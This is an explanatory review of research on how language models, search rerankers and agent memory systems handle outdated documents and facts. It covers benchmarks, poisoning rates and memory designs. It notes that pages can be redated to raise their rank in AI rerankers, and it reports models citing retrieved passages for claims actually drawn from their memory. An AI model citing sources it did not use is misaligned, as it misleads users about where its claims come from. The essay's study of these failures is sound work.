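Some systems have a language model rerank the top search results by relevance. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested whether dates influence this reranking. For each of 129 search queries, a model ranked 100 passages. The researchers then added an invented publication date to the start of each passage, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the last, left the text otherwise unchanged, and had the model rank them again.

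All seven models ranked passages higher when they looked newer. The average date of the top ten moved 0.8 to 4.8 years later, depending on the model and the set of queries, and one passage moved 95 places. Larger models generally changed their rankings less. Ranking by date alone would have moved the average by 90 years, so relevance still counted for much more than age.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The top ten passages started with the oldest dates, so even a random change to the top ten makes it look newer. A second ranking with the same date on every passage would show how much of the shift is noise, but the paper doesn't describe one.

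In another test, four open models chose between pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. The researchers dated each model's first choice 1980 and the other passage 2025, then asked again. The share of cases in which a model switched to the passage dated 2025 ranged from 9% (Qwen 2.5 72B) to 25% (Llama 3 8B). This test also lacked a control with equal dates. The switches may not be mistakes, since picking the newer of two equally relevant passages is often sensible.

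A preference for newer documents is clearly a mistake when their dates are misleading. Fang and colleagues point out that website owners can reset a "last updated" date with a trivial edit, and that search engines often reward pages that look fresh. Their results suggest that such an edit could also raise a page's position in an AI reranker's results. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of AI answers about statutes, notes that a bias towards recent material can arise both during retrieval and when the model reasons about the retrieved documents. The search could therefore retrieve an old law that is still valid, and the model could still favour a newer text in its answer.

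### The cost of ignoring or trusting dates

If a system ignores dates, it chooses between the old and new returns pages largely by chance. If it relies on dates too heavily, it ranks the guarantee page too low and lets anyone raise a page's rank by changing its date. HoH's scores give a rough idea of how serious each mistake is. Removing an outdated passage that competes with a current one raises Llama 3.1 70B's score by about 22 points, from 67.0 to 88.7. Removing the current passage and keeping the outdated one lowers it by about 134 points, from 67.0 to −67.1. A date rule would need to make the first change about six times as often as the second to break even.

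The second change can easily happen if the old page has the later date, for example after a redesign. HoH rarely tests this, because its outdated documents are mostly earlier versions of the same article and therefore have earlier dates.

A more cautious rule would compare dates only between documents that appear to state the same fact, as Murshed's reordering roughly does. The search would then no longer compare the guarantee page's date with those of kettle announcements. But Murshed's main test assumes that the latest statement is always the current one, which isn't true for the shop in late June, when the new policy is online but not yet in force.

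The system could also adjust the age penalty to the question, with a strong penalty for share prices and none for historical facts. FreshQA's categories could be used to sort the questions. Facts that stay the same for years and then change suddenly are harder to handle. The shop's returns period had been 30 days for more than two years, so a system that classed facts by how often they had changed would have called it slow-changing on 30 June, the day before it changed.

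## Why models follow outdated documents

Suppose the search finds only the shop's old returns page, but the model learned the new 14-day limit during training. If the model follows the page, it gets wrong a question it would have answered correctly from memory. Ouyang and colleagues found that outdated passages mislead models, but some of those models may never have known the current fact. To show that the document causes the error, a test has to use questions the model can answer correctly without the document.

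*Stale-Document Poisoning* reports such a test. Three researchers at the University of Southern Denmark collected 317 "knowledge reversals", cases where an official source once supported one answer and now supports another. Of these, 87 are in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. The paper's examples include *Chevron*, a precedent that made American courts defer to federal agencies for four decades until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. Each item has a question, the current answer, the old answer and a short document supporting each answer.

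### Right answers that turn wrong

The researchers asked each question without a document and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly. They then asked again with the outdated document in the prompt. The poisoning rate $P$ is the share of these answers that stopped being correct:

$$P = \frac{\text{right without a document, not right with the outdated one}}{\text{right without a document}}$$

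*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) uses an almost identical measure for retrieval in general and calls it the Parametric Suppression Rate. In both measures, a wrong answer doesn't count against the document if the model also gets the question wrong without the document.

The outdated documents were very short. In the most neutral version, the prompt contained one line, "Retrieved documentation from" a given year, followed by the old recommendation. The researchers also tried calling the document the "most current" one, and ordering the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge. They tested every combination on medical questions, 53 for Llama 3.1 8B and 51 for Qwen 2.5 7B:

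| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral label | 30% | 37% |
| "Most current" label | 34% | 61% |
| Neutral label and order to follow | 66% | 75% |
| "Most current" label and order to follow | 66% | 76% |

The order made 19 more answers wrong in each model and corrected none. These higher rates partly measure obedience, because a model that repeats the old recommendation is following the prompt. Operators write such orders because they want answers to come from their own documents, but the 30% and 37% rates are better evidence of what models do when left to choose.

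Even those figures apply only to medicine. With the neutral label, Llama's rate was between 15% and 17% in the other three fields, and Qwen's was between 29% and 44%. The larger comparison of models and fields used the harshest prompt, with both the false "most current" label and the order:

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
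| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |

Larger models followed outdated documents more often in medicine and less often in software, so size alone doesn't protect against them. Small differences in the table mean little because some cells contain fewer than 40 questions, and the automatic judge's scores differed from human labels on 7.5% of a sample.

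The researchers also gave six open models the current medical documents, with the same instruction to follow them. These documents corrected 97% to 100% of the answers that the models had gotten wrong without a document, and turned no right answer wrong. This rules out the possibility that any added document confuses the models. But it doesn't show that they follow current and outdated documents equally readily, because the current documents contradicted wrong answers, while the outdated ones contradicted right answers. The models followed the outdated documents in 66% to 91% of the medical cases where they had been right, so a correct memory does seem to make them somewhat less likely to follow a document that contradicts it.

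GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, answered at least 92% of the questions in each field correctly without documents. When given an outdated document, it abandoned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine (89%), 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The paper doesn't specify the prompt for this test. GPT-5.5 was probably ordered to follow the document, because the paper reports this result alongside others that used that order, and its appendix gives the order as the standard wording. If so, the 89% should be compared with Llama 70B's 91%, and no one has measured how often GPT-5.5 abandons correct answers under the neutral label.

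### The same document on two dates

An outdated document and a current one differ in content as well as age. To separate the effects of content and age, the researchers took 50 reversals with a known changeover date and asked the same question about each one twice, with the same document and the same two answer options. They changed only the date given for the question, from before the changeover to after it. In the shop example, this would mean showing the model the old page and asking about returns as if it were 25 June, when the 30-day rule applies, and then as if it were 10 July, when it doesn't.

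The measure $G$ is the fall in the share of old answers once the document has expired:

$$G = R_{\text{valid}} - R_{\text{expired}}$$

Here $R$ is the share of questions on which the model picks the old answer. A model that always follows the document or always ignores it scores 0. A perfect score is 1. In one version, the prompt gave only the document's date and the question date. In two others, it also stated when the document stopped applying, in a sentence in one and in a small table in the other.

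| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, Qwen 72B switched from the old answer to the new one in 6 of 50 cases, and Llama 70B in 7. With a stated end date, the large models switched in 47 to 50 cases. The small models still often failed, even though the task then only required comparing two dates.

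The researchers' conclusion that models have the information they need but don't use it reliably is only partly right, because the end date is new information. A model told only that a page is from March 2024 and that today is 10 July 2026 can't infer from those dates that the rule lapsed on 30 June. It would have to recall the change and roughly when it happened, and the researchers did not limit this test to changes the models could recall. A careful person with no other knowledge of the shop would also answer "30 days" on both dates, though perhaps with less confidence in July.

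The test with a stated end date is also easier than real use. It had only two options, so a model that rejected the old answer had to choose the right one. A customer asking an open question needs the new rule, and a model can't get that rule just from the old one's end date.

Another experiment gives stronger evidence that models fail to use what they can work out about whether a document is current. The researchers showed the two small models each medical recommendation with its date and the question date, then asked whether it was current, superseded or uncertain. Qwen labelled 86 of the 87 current recommendations "current" but only 10 of the 87 outdated ones, and it labelled most of the rest "uncertain". When a separate prompt told it to follow the document, it failed on 36 of the 49 questions whose outdated documents it had marked as uncertain. Llama was less discerning, labelling all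 87 outdated recommendations "superseded" but also 39 of the current ones. Both models could have been judging by the document's age alone, but the doubts Qwen expressed when asked directly mostly had no effect on its answers.

### Tracing the date through the model

The researchers then applied activation patching to examine how the large models use a stated end date. A language model processes text in layers, and after each layer it has an internal state, a long list of numbers, for every word or word fragment. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two nearly identical prompts, copy part of the internal state from the first run into the second, and measure how the second answer changes. If it moves towards the first answer, the copied part influences the model's decision.

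The two prompts differed only in the question date. For each model, the researchers selected 20 items on which it already preferred the right answer for both dates. They copied the model's internal state at the date from the prompt where the document was valid into the prompt where it had expired. They measured the effect in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. An increase of one logit multiplies the odds of an answer by about 2.7.

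The copied state moved the preference towards the old answer by 23.1 logits in Qwen 72B and 7.8 in Llama 70B, as much as changing the date itself. Copying the state at the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, moved it by less than 0.05. But this result is close to guaranteed, because the two prompts differed only in one date and the researchers made the copy at the very start of the computation, which in effect replaced one date with the other.

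The later layers are more informative. The influence of the question date had to travel from its place in the prompt to the end, where the model forms its answer. In Llama, 75% of the effect had arrived by layer 39, and in Qwen, 80% had arrived by layer 63. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text, contributed first. The researchers used 10 of the items to select individual attention heads, the small units that move this information, and then tested those heads on the other 10. Eight of the ten heads in Qwen and seven of the fifteen in Llama still had a clear effect.

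The same heads helped the models compare ordinary dates and decide whether a number was above a threshold. One group of heads in Llama accounted for 39% of the effect for expired documents, 36% for plain date comparisons and 35% for numbers. So the models probably recognise expired documents through a general ability to compare two values, rather than a special mechanism. This ability cannot help if one of the values is missing from the prompt.

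Finding these heads did not lead to a fix. In another test on the small models, the researchers replaced the internal state at the last word of the prompt with the state from a run without the outdated document. The current answer became the preferred one in only 1 of 39 cases for Qwen and 2 of 37 for Llama. One likely reason is that the outdated text was still in the prompt, so the model could draw on it again as it wrote.

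### A reranker that uses dates

If models don't reliably discount outdated documents, a system can try to remove them before the model reads anything. The researchers built a reranker that takes the four best matches for a question and gives each of them a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{m + r}{2} + \frac{n}{10}$$

Here $m$ measures how closely the document's vector matches the question's, and $r$ is the document's year, rescaled so the oldest year in the index is 0 and the newest is 1. The last value, $n$, is 1 if the text explicitly mentions replacing something older, and 0 otherwise.

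In a shop index that runs from 2016 to 2026, the old returns page from 2024 has $r = 0.8$ and the new one has $r = 1$, which gives the new page an advantage of 0.1. If the new page also includes a notice that it replaces the old policy, the advantage is 0.2. The old page will still rank first if its match score is more than 0.4 higher. Because the formula adds points for recency instead of multiplying the whole score, it cannot lower a valid old page's rank as much as the Gaussian penalty does. But it uses only the year, so it cannot distinguish between versions issued in January and June of the same year.

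The test index contained one current and two outdated documents for each question. With correct dates, the reranker lowered the share of wrong answers in all four comparisons:

| Field and model | Plain search | Reranker, correct dates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% | 54% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70% | 61% |
| Medicine, Qwen 2.5 7B | 61% | 56% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62% | 53% |

These are gains of 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, but more than half of the answers remained wrong. The paper calls these rates poisoning too, but the 1,496 recorded answers are as many as there would be if all 187 legal and medical questions were counted under every condition. The rates therefore seem to include questions that the models would have got wrong without any document, and they are not comparable with $P$.

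Without dates, three of the four comparisons improved by 1 to 4 points and one got slightly worse, but none of the changes was statistically significant. With incorrect dates, the reranker never chose the current document, so it did worse than plain search. An earlier trial had eliminated poisoning for GPT-4o and a Claude model, but it used idealised conditions, and the researchers say the result is not a realistic estimate.

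### One old statement among four

Real prompts often contain both the old and the new version of a fact. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the old version does more harm than other extra text. They used a benchmark that gives the system a long list of numbered statements as its memory, where a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one on the same subject. For example, one statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one names Thomas Kyd, so Kyd is the correct answer under the test's rules.

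For each of 74 questions with such a conflict, the researchers built two prompts of four statements. One contained the latest statement and three unrelated ones. The other replaced one of the unrelated statements with the obsolete statement. Both prompts had the same instructions, which told the model to use only the numbered statements, even against ordinary world knowledge, and to treat higher numbers as newer.

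| Model | Latest and three unrelated | Latest, obsolete and two unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74 of 74 (100%) | 33 of 74 (44.6%) |
| Qwen 3 14B | 74 of 74 (100%) | 65 of 74 (87.8%) |

In all 50 cases where the substitution made an answer wrong, the model gave the obsolete value. The prompts were almost the same length, so length cannot explain the drop. The perfect scores in the first column are less impressive than they look because only one of the four statements was relevant to the question.

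When a prompt contains both the old and new versions, adding more text can lower accuracy. In a separate test, keyword search filled the prompt with statements up to a token limit for each of the benchmark's 100 questions. As the limit rose from 64 tokens (about four statements) to 512 (about 34), Qwen 2.5's accuracy fell from 45% to 32%, although every prompt included the latest statement. When the search covered a longer list of statements, the same increase lowered accuracy from 69% to 58%.

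### Obsolete or just familiar?

Most of the "obsolete" statements in this benchmark are true, which gives them an advantage unrelated to their age. The facts come from *MQuAKE* (2023), a test set that replaces real facts from Wikidata with invented ones. In the substitution experiment, the capital of France "changes" from Paris to Harare, and the official language of Japan from Japanese to Swedish. A model may answer "Paris" because it favors the older statement, or just because it learned that answer in training.

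The results without any memory show how strong this bias could be. Qwen 2.5 got none of the 74 conflict questions right, as expected, since their "correct" answers are false, but it answered 19 of the 26 others correctly from its own knowledge. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't separate age from familiarity. They suggest reversing the order, so that the familiar fact comes last, or using unfamiliar subjects.

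Two other studies used questions with no familiar answer. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of updates such as "visual art: Pollock" and later "visual art: seascape", then asked for the latest value in each of 46 categories. No value was truer than another, so the right answer depended only on the order of the updates. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of updates grew, and the wrong answers were mostly earlier values. Marking earlier entries as outdated in the text barely helped.

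Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, repeated the test on 39 models. Average accuracy on the latest value was 94% when each category had three values and 3% when it had 300. In 56% of errors, the model gave an earlier value from the right category. Models almost never invented a value. Scores varied widely between models. On a scale with a maximum of about 188, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 170 and OpenAI's o1 scored 22. Wang and Sun had found that larger models resist old values better, but size made no clear difference in this larger sample.

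Old values can therefore mislead models even when common knowledge doesn't support them. But the effect seems small when there are only a few versions, given the 94% result. One obsolete statement lowered Qwen 2.5's score by more than 55 points, while in the test with arbitrary values, the average model made few errors with two old values in each of 46 categories. The comparison is rough because the models and prompts differ, but familiarity probably explains much of Qwen's drop.

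*Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (2026) shows that models can overcome the familiar answer on this benchmark when the task is split into two steps. The model first lists every value it finds with its number, and a separate step then picks the one with the highest number. GPT-4o answered 93% of the single-fact questions correctly this way, from a much longer list of statements. Splitting the task raised accuracy by 10.8 points on average. Having ordinary code instead of the model make the final choice accounted for only about 2 points, so models can usually pick the newest value when this is a separate step.

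Familiarity cannot explain the poisoning results in the same way, because the models in those tests already gave the current answer without a document. But a model's memory can contain both versions. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found cases in four open models where the model gave an outdated answer but could also produce the newer fact. Putting a date at the start of the prompt brought out the newer fact in 61% to 81% of these cases. An outdated document may therefore change a model's answer partly by reinforcing an old answer that the model was already almost as likely to give as the new one, though *Stale-Document Poisoning* doesn't test this.

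### When following the text is right

Researchers studied conflicts between a model's memory and its context well before they turned to outdated documents. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped the names in passages to test whether models would follow the altered text. Later work used more persuasive false evidence and real documents, and ClashEval, a 2024 benchmark, measured how the outcome depends on the quality of the evidence. At the time, a common goal was to make models follow the text more closely, since retrieval cannot correct a model that ignores the retrieved text.

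Context-aware decoding, a 2024 method by Shi and colleagues, does this without retraining. At each step, the model scores possible next words $y$ twice, once with the document $c$ and once without it, and the method amplifies the difference:

$$\text{score}(y) = (1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y \mid c, x) - \alpha\,\text{logit}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose that with the old returns page in the prompt, the model gives "30 days" a logit of 2 and "14 days" a logit of 1, so it would choose "30 days" with a probability of 73%. Without the page, the logits are 0 for "30 days" and 1.5 for "14 days". With $\alpha = 0.5$, the new scores are 3 and 0.75, and the probability of "30 days" rises to 90%. The formula would give the same boost to a current page, because it doesn't account for whether the page still applies.

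Training a model to obey its context involves the same trade-off. It corrects answers where the model's memory is wrong and the document is current, and it spoils answers where the reverse is true. The balance depends on how often the search returns outdated documents and how much the model already knows. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy without documents and $s$ the share of questions for which it receives only an outdated document. If current documents always lead to the right answer, and outdated ones never correct a wrong answer, retrieval improves overall accuracy only when

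$$s < \frac{1-a}{1-a(1-P)}$$

Calculated from the medical results for models told to follow the document, this limit is 46% for Llama 8B, 28% for Llama 70B, and only about 5% for GPT-5.5, assuming GPT-5.5 answered all 87 medical questions. A model with a better memory gains less from current documents and can lose more from outdated ones. These limits apply to questions like those in the benchmark, where the models knew most of the answers. For a shop's returns policy or this morning's news, $a$ may be close to zero, in which case following the document loses almost no correct answers.

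It isn't clear to what extent training causes this behaviour. *Stale-Document Poisoning* includes a small comparison of models before and after they were trained to follow instructions, but the results depended on the model and the choice of questions, and the researchers draw no conclusion from it.

Telling a model to be more sceptical of retrieved text has so far helped mainly with errors other than outdated information. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash passages that a model had deliberately altered. An instruction to override the text when it conflicts with established facts raised accuracy from 63.0% to 73.5%. Accuracy rose from 58.4% to 79.3% on passages with swapped names, but only from 68.8% to 70.0%, which is within the margin of error, on passages with changes involving time. A swapped name often contradicts something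 the model learned well in training, but an outdated rule was an established fact until recently, so the instruction may not lead the model to override it.

Relying more on memory also causes problems. *Task Matters* (2026) found that prompts that increase a model's reliance on context help with tasks that need only the text but harm those that need the model's own knowledge, so no single setting suits every task. *Cited but Unused* (2026) examined answers in which the model relied on memory but cited a retrieved passage. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 35 cited claims came from memory, and none of the cited passages contained the value the model gave. An automatic checker that compared each claim with its cited passage did little better than chance at detecting the claims from memory. On average, it rated them as better supported than claims that came from the text.

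## Outdated facts in the memories that AI agents keep

An agent is a system in which a language model works through a long task or a long series of conversations. The model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so many agents keep notes about the user or the task. These notes go out of date like any other corpus. When the shop changed its returns policy, it published a new page that a crawler could eventually find, but nobody publishes a page when a user changes jobs or moves house. The agent can learn of the change only from the user, who may mention it in passing without knowing that a stored note depends on it.

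### How agents write and update notes

In a typical memory system, a model picks out statements worth keeping, such as "lives in Leeds", from each conversation, and the system stores each one as a note with its vector. For each new statement, the system looks up similar notes and decides whether to add the statement, change an old note or delete one. When the user later asks a question, the system searches the notes as it would search documents.

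Some systems also revise their notes between conversations. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement about ChatGPT's memory, ChatGPT originally saved notes only when given a strong cue, such as a request to remember something, and these notes tended to become outdated. A background process now uses past conversations to rewrite them.

Murshed tested three deployed memory systems (Mem0, Graphiti and LangMem) and a reconstruction of the published method ERASE on 150 of the changing Wikidata facts. Qwen 2.5 14B then answered questions using the notes that each system returned.

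| Memory system | Model managing the notes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Every statement kept | None | 57% |
| Mem0, newer version | Qwen 2.5 14B | 63% |
| Mem0, older version | Qwen 2.5 14B | 72% |
| Graphiti, as installed | Qwen 2.5 14B | 59% |
| Graphiti, valid notes ranked first | Qwen 2.5 14B | 89% |
| LangMem | Qwen 2.5 14B | 83% |
| LangMem | GLM-4.6 | 61% |
| ERASE | Qwen 2.5 14B | 87% |
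| ERASE | GLM-4.6 | 98% |

Each system had a different problem. Graphiti correctly marked most replaced statements as invalid, but its default search ignored the marks. The newer version of Mem0 no longer compared new statements with old ones. LangMem did worse with GLM-4.6 because that model merged old and new values into one history.

ERASE has a model keep, rewrite or delete the five stored facts closest to each new one. This worked best of all with GLM-4.6, but Qwen also deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement didn't mention. The search then returned no version of 13% of the facts. Even with GLM-4.6, accuracy fell to 81% when later statements used short names, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", because the system often failed to find the older fact.

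Murshed also tested how leaving old versions in the store affects accuracy. Two stores returned the same statement first for each of the 468 test questions, and that statement was current for 99% of them, but one store also returned older versions below it. Without dates, Qwen answered 98% of questions correctly when it didn't see the older versions and 33% when it did, a drop similar to the one Poikarayil and colleagues found when they added a single obsolete statement. When the prompt showed the year of each statement, both scores were 98%. Showing dates therefore worked as well as deleting old statements in this test, where every date was right.

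### One move, several expired notes

These tests all replace one value with another, such as a cyclist's old team with the new one, but a change in someone's life usually affects several notes at once. Suppose an assistant has six notes about a user, who then writes, "Can you help me set up broadband in my new flat in Bristol?"

| Stored note | After the move |
|---|---|
| Lives in Leeds | Wrong |
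| Cycles to work in 20 minutes | Almost certainly wrong |
| Goes to the gym on Mill Street | Probably wrong |
| Sees Dr Shah for check-ups | Probably wrong before long |
| Has a sister in Leeds | Still right |
| Is allergic to penicillin | Still right |

The user never says that any of these notes has expired. The commute, gym and doctor notes don't mention either city, so a search for notes similar to the message could easily miss them. A search for "Leeds" would find the note about the sister, which is still right. To find the expired notes, the system has to infer what a move changes, and it can't be certain. The user might keep the same doctor for months, or the flat might be a second home.

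In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) call this an implicit conflict and distinguish two kinds. In a co-referential conflict, the old and new statements concern the same thing, such as the user's address. In a propagated conflict, a change in one thing makes a note about another wrong, such as when the user's move makes a note about their commute wrong.

### Detecting a change and acting on it

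STALE is a benchmark of 400 such conflicts, half of each kind. A language model wrote the old and new statements, and human experts reviewed and edited them. The researchers turned each statement into a conversation and placed both conversations among unrelated ones, creating a history of up to 150,000 tokens (words or word fragments).

Each conflict comes with three questions, for a total of 1,200. In one example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The detection question is whether the user still commutes by bike. The premise question requests a bike maintenance plan on the assumption that the user still cycles daily, and the model should point out that this assumption is outdated. The action question requests a commute plan for the week, and the model should leave out cycling without being reminded of the injury.

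The researchers gave ordinary models the whole history, shortened where necessary but always including both key conversations. The memory systems all used GPT-4o mini. The scores below average the two kinds of conflict:

| Model or memory system | Detects the change | Rejects the old premise | Acts on the new state | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
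| Qwen 3.5 27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| Mem0 | 10.3% | 0.5% | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Propagated conflicts were harder for nearly every system. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, detected 92% of the co-referential changes and 69% of the propagated ones. GPT-4o mini scored lower with four of the five existing memory systems than it did by itself.

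Some of the "failures" may be reasonable. A question that assumes the user cycles daily is newer evidence than the broken leg, which may have healed by then. In another example, the benchmark treats "lives in Portland" as expired after the user finds a bark scorpion, driven indoors by dry heat, in a boot, but the user could have been on holiday. In such cases, it is sensible for a model to ask for confirmation, but not to plan around the old state without saying so.

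LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the detection and premise questions. Even with that evidence, it incorrectly answered 56% of the detection questions and 99% of the premise questions. The main problem came earlier, when the system stored the new statement. It found the old note in 60.5% of cases but classified only 3.3% of those notes as needing an update.

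CUPMEM, a prototype from the same team, does more at this step. It files notes by subject, and when a conversation suggests a change, it searches related subjects too, so news of a move also brings up notes about commuting. A model then keeps each old note, marks it stale, replaces it or marks the current value as unknown. When answering, the system can treat only active notes as current facts. CUPMEM raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%.

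The researchers fixed CUPMEM's list of subjects before the evaluation and built it separately from the benchmark's topics, which makes the result more credible. However, they still designed both the test and the system. CUPMEM acted on the new state in only 37.5% of cases, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro. This was its weakest score, on the measure closest to ordinary use.

Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, explain why failures on this third test are difficult to fix by checking answers. A draft can recommend a class at the old gym without stating that the user lives in Leeds. When a GPT-5.5 checker looked for outdated assumptions in drafts, it found 88% of them for detection questions and all of them for premise questions, but only 38% for open-ended requests. Their system therefore also lists what has changed in the user's life and tests whether the draft depends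 on the old version of each item.

With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the answers, this raised the STALE score from 39.5% to 73.6%. But the system also triggered a rewrite for 80% of test cases in which nothing had changed, mostly to add a question asking the user to confirm something. A version that made only repairs cut that rate to 3% and still scored 72.3%. There was no significant improvement on a harder set of 120 scenarios.

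### Training a model to keep the current version

CUPMEM and the system by Sun and He add checks around a model without changing it. Patel (2026), in *Supersede*, tried to train the model. Patel first measured the problem with 78 questions from an existing benchmark, all about facts that change between conversations. In one condition, models saw all the relevant conversations at once. In the other, they read the conversations one at a time, rewrote a note of at most 300 characters after each, and answered from the note alone. GPT-5.4 scored 92% with the conversations and 77% with the note.

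On 25 of the questions, adding dozens of unrelated conversations lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 68% to 28%. Accuracy stayed at 28% even when the model's note could be 24 times as long.

These results show that models lose information when they condense it, but not that changed facts are more likely to be lost. GPT-5.4 said it had no information about Rachel when asked where she had moved. The note had lost the fact altogether instead of keeping the old version. Patel reports no comparison with facts that never changed, which would show how much of the drop occurs whether or not a fact changes.

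For training, Patel defined the reward for an answer as

$$r = r_{\text{current}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{stale}}$$

where $r_{\text{current}}$ is 1 if the answer gives the current value and 0 otherwise, $r_{\text{stale}}$ is −1 if it gives an outdated one and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The reported training run used only the first term. A small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, attempted each of its artificial training tasks several times, and the training made its more successful attempts more likely.

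The average reward rose from 0.66 to 0.97. The run stopped when nearly every attempt succeeded, because the model then had no differences between attempts to learn from. On the 78 real test questions, correct answers rose from 7 (9.0%) to 13 (16.7%). This is encouraging because the model had trained only on artificial conversations, but six more correct answers from one run can't establish how large the effect is. The run also left out the penalty for outdated answers, so it can't show whether that penalty helps.

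Rewarding a model for giving the latest value could also teach it to accept updates too readily. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on genuine changes and on false statements that contradict a stable fact. LangMem did best on genuine changes, with 50% of answers correct, but scored only 19% when the later statement was false. MemOS scored 38% on genuine changes and 44% on false statements, while Mem0 scored 12% and 19%. The test used only 12 simulated users, but the results suggest that a system can get better at updating without getting better at judging which statements to accept.

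### What OpenAI's 75.1% measures

Patel cites OpenAI's own evaluation as evidence that commercial systems have the same problem. The success rate for "updating outdated context" was 75.1%, up from 9.4% in 2024. The Decoder's news report on the new memory system, *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, also gives the 75.1% figure and reports 52.2% for the 2025 version.

OpenAI describes a narrower test than Patel's wording suggests. It uses prompts "where the passage of time materially affects the correct answer or recommendation". For example, after the trip is over, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July should become a note that they went. The system can use the calendar to update this note because it includes an end date, but it had no such date for the user's move to Bristol.

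The 75.1% therefore doesn't measure how often ChatGPT updates its notes after a user mentions a change in passing, and it isn't comparable with the STALE scores. OpenAI has not released the questions or the method, as Patel points out, so outsiders can't check the figure. According to Patel, Google's documentation for Gemini states that updates to a user's profile can lag by days.

### Following the consequences without deleting the past

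Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, propose recording which notes depend on which others. This adapts an idea from the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, programs that withdrew a conclusion when one of its premises no longer held. PACMI stores notes as a network. A "supports" link runs from a fact to a claim based on it, and a "used by" link runs from a claim to a decision based on it.

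In the Leeds example, the note about a 20-minute commute depends on the address, and a plan to leave home at 8:10 depends on the commute. When the user mentions the Bristol flat, a model compares the message with the stored notes and identifies the address as replaced. PACMI marks the address "superseded", then follows the links and marks the commute "needs verification" and the departure plan "historical only". The sister's note isn't linked to the address, so it stays "active".

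PACMI keeps the text of every note and uses these labels to rank the notes. For a question about the present, an active note gains 0.12 points and a superseded one loses 0.22. For a question about the past, the ranking favours the old notes. Before the model answers, a separate check looks for outdated assumptions in the question and, if it finds any, adds the current fact to the prompt.

The researchers tested this on 100 cases, each with one question about the present, one that assumed the old fact and one about the past:

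| Method | Present | Old fact assumed | Past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vector search | 95% | 28% | 100% |
| Model rewrites notes in place | 100% | 47% | 42% |
| Linked notes without validity labels | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| PACMI | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Rewriting notes in place worked for questions about the present but erased the information needed to answer questions about the past. The user in Bristol may still need the Leeds address for a tax form, or the old doctor's name to transfer medical records. Keeping old notes also lets the system undo mistakes. If the flat turns out to be a second home, the system can restore the address it had marked as replaced, whereas a system that overwrote the address would have to ask for it again. *MoM* (2026), another memory design, likewise recommends keeping replaced records as history but not as active notes.

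There is less evidence that following the links improves answers. Without this step, PACMI's errors rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, a difference that is not quite statistically significant. Removing the check for outdated assumptions raised errors much more, from 3 to 50 out of 100 on questions that assumed the old fact. Each case had only six old notes, and the prompt had room for five entries, so the model nearly always saw the new information whether or not the labels were right. An agent with thousands of notes might benefit more from following the links.

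A real agent would also have to find the links itself, whereas Wang and colleagues supplied them. Every linked note in their test was affected by the change, so the test couldn't show whether PACMI retires too many notes. If the gym on Mill Street belonged to a chain with a branch in Bristol, for example, the user's membership would still be valid after the move.

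## What a model remembers and where its knowledge ends

An agent can rewrite a note and an operator can rebuild an index, but neither can easily edit what a model learned in training. As the world changes, this knowledge becomes more outdated, which researchers call temporal drift.

*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou et al., 2021) measured how much worse language models predict text written after their training data ends. One model trained on news and scientific abstracts from before 2018. A second trained on the same amount of text, but some of it came from 2018 and 2019. When both were tested on text from those two years, the first model did worse, and its disadvantage grew as the text got further from the end of its training data. A larger model had the same problem. These models were tiny by today's standards, and predicting words is not the same as answering questions, so only the general pattern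 still applies. The decline starts where a model's knowledge ends, and that date is surprisingly hard to establish.

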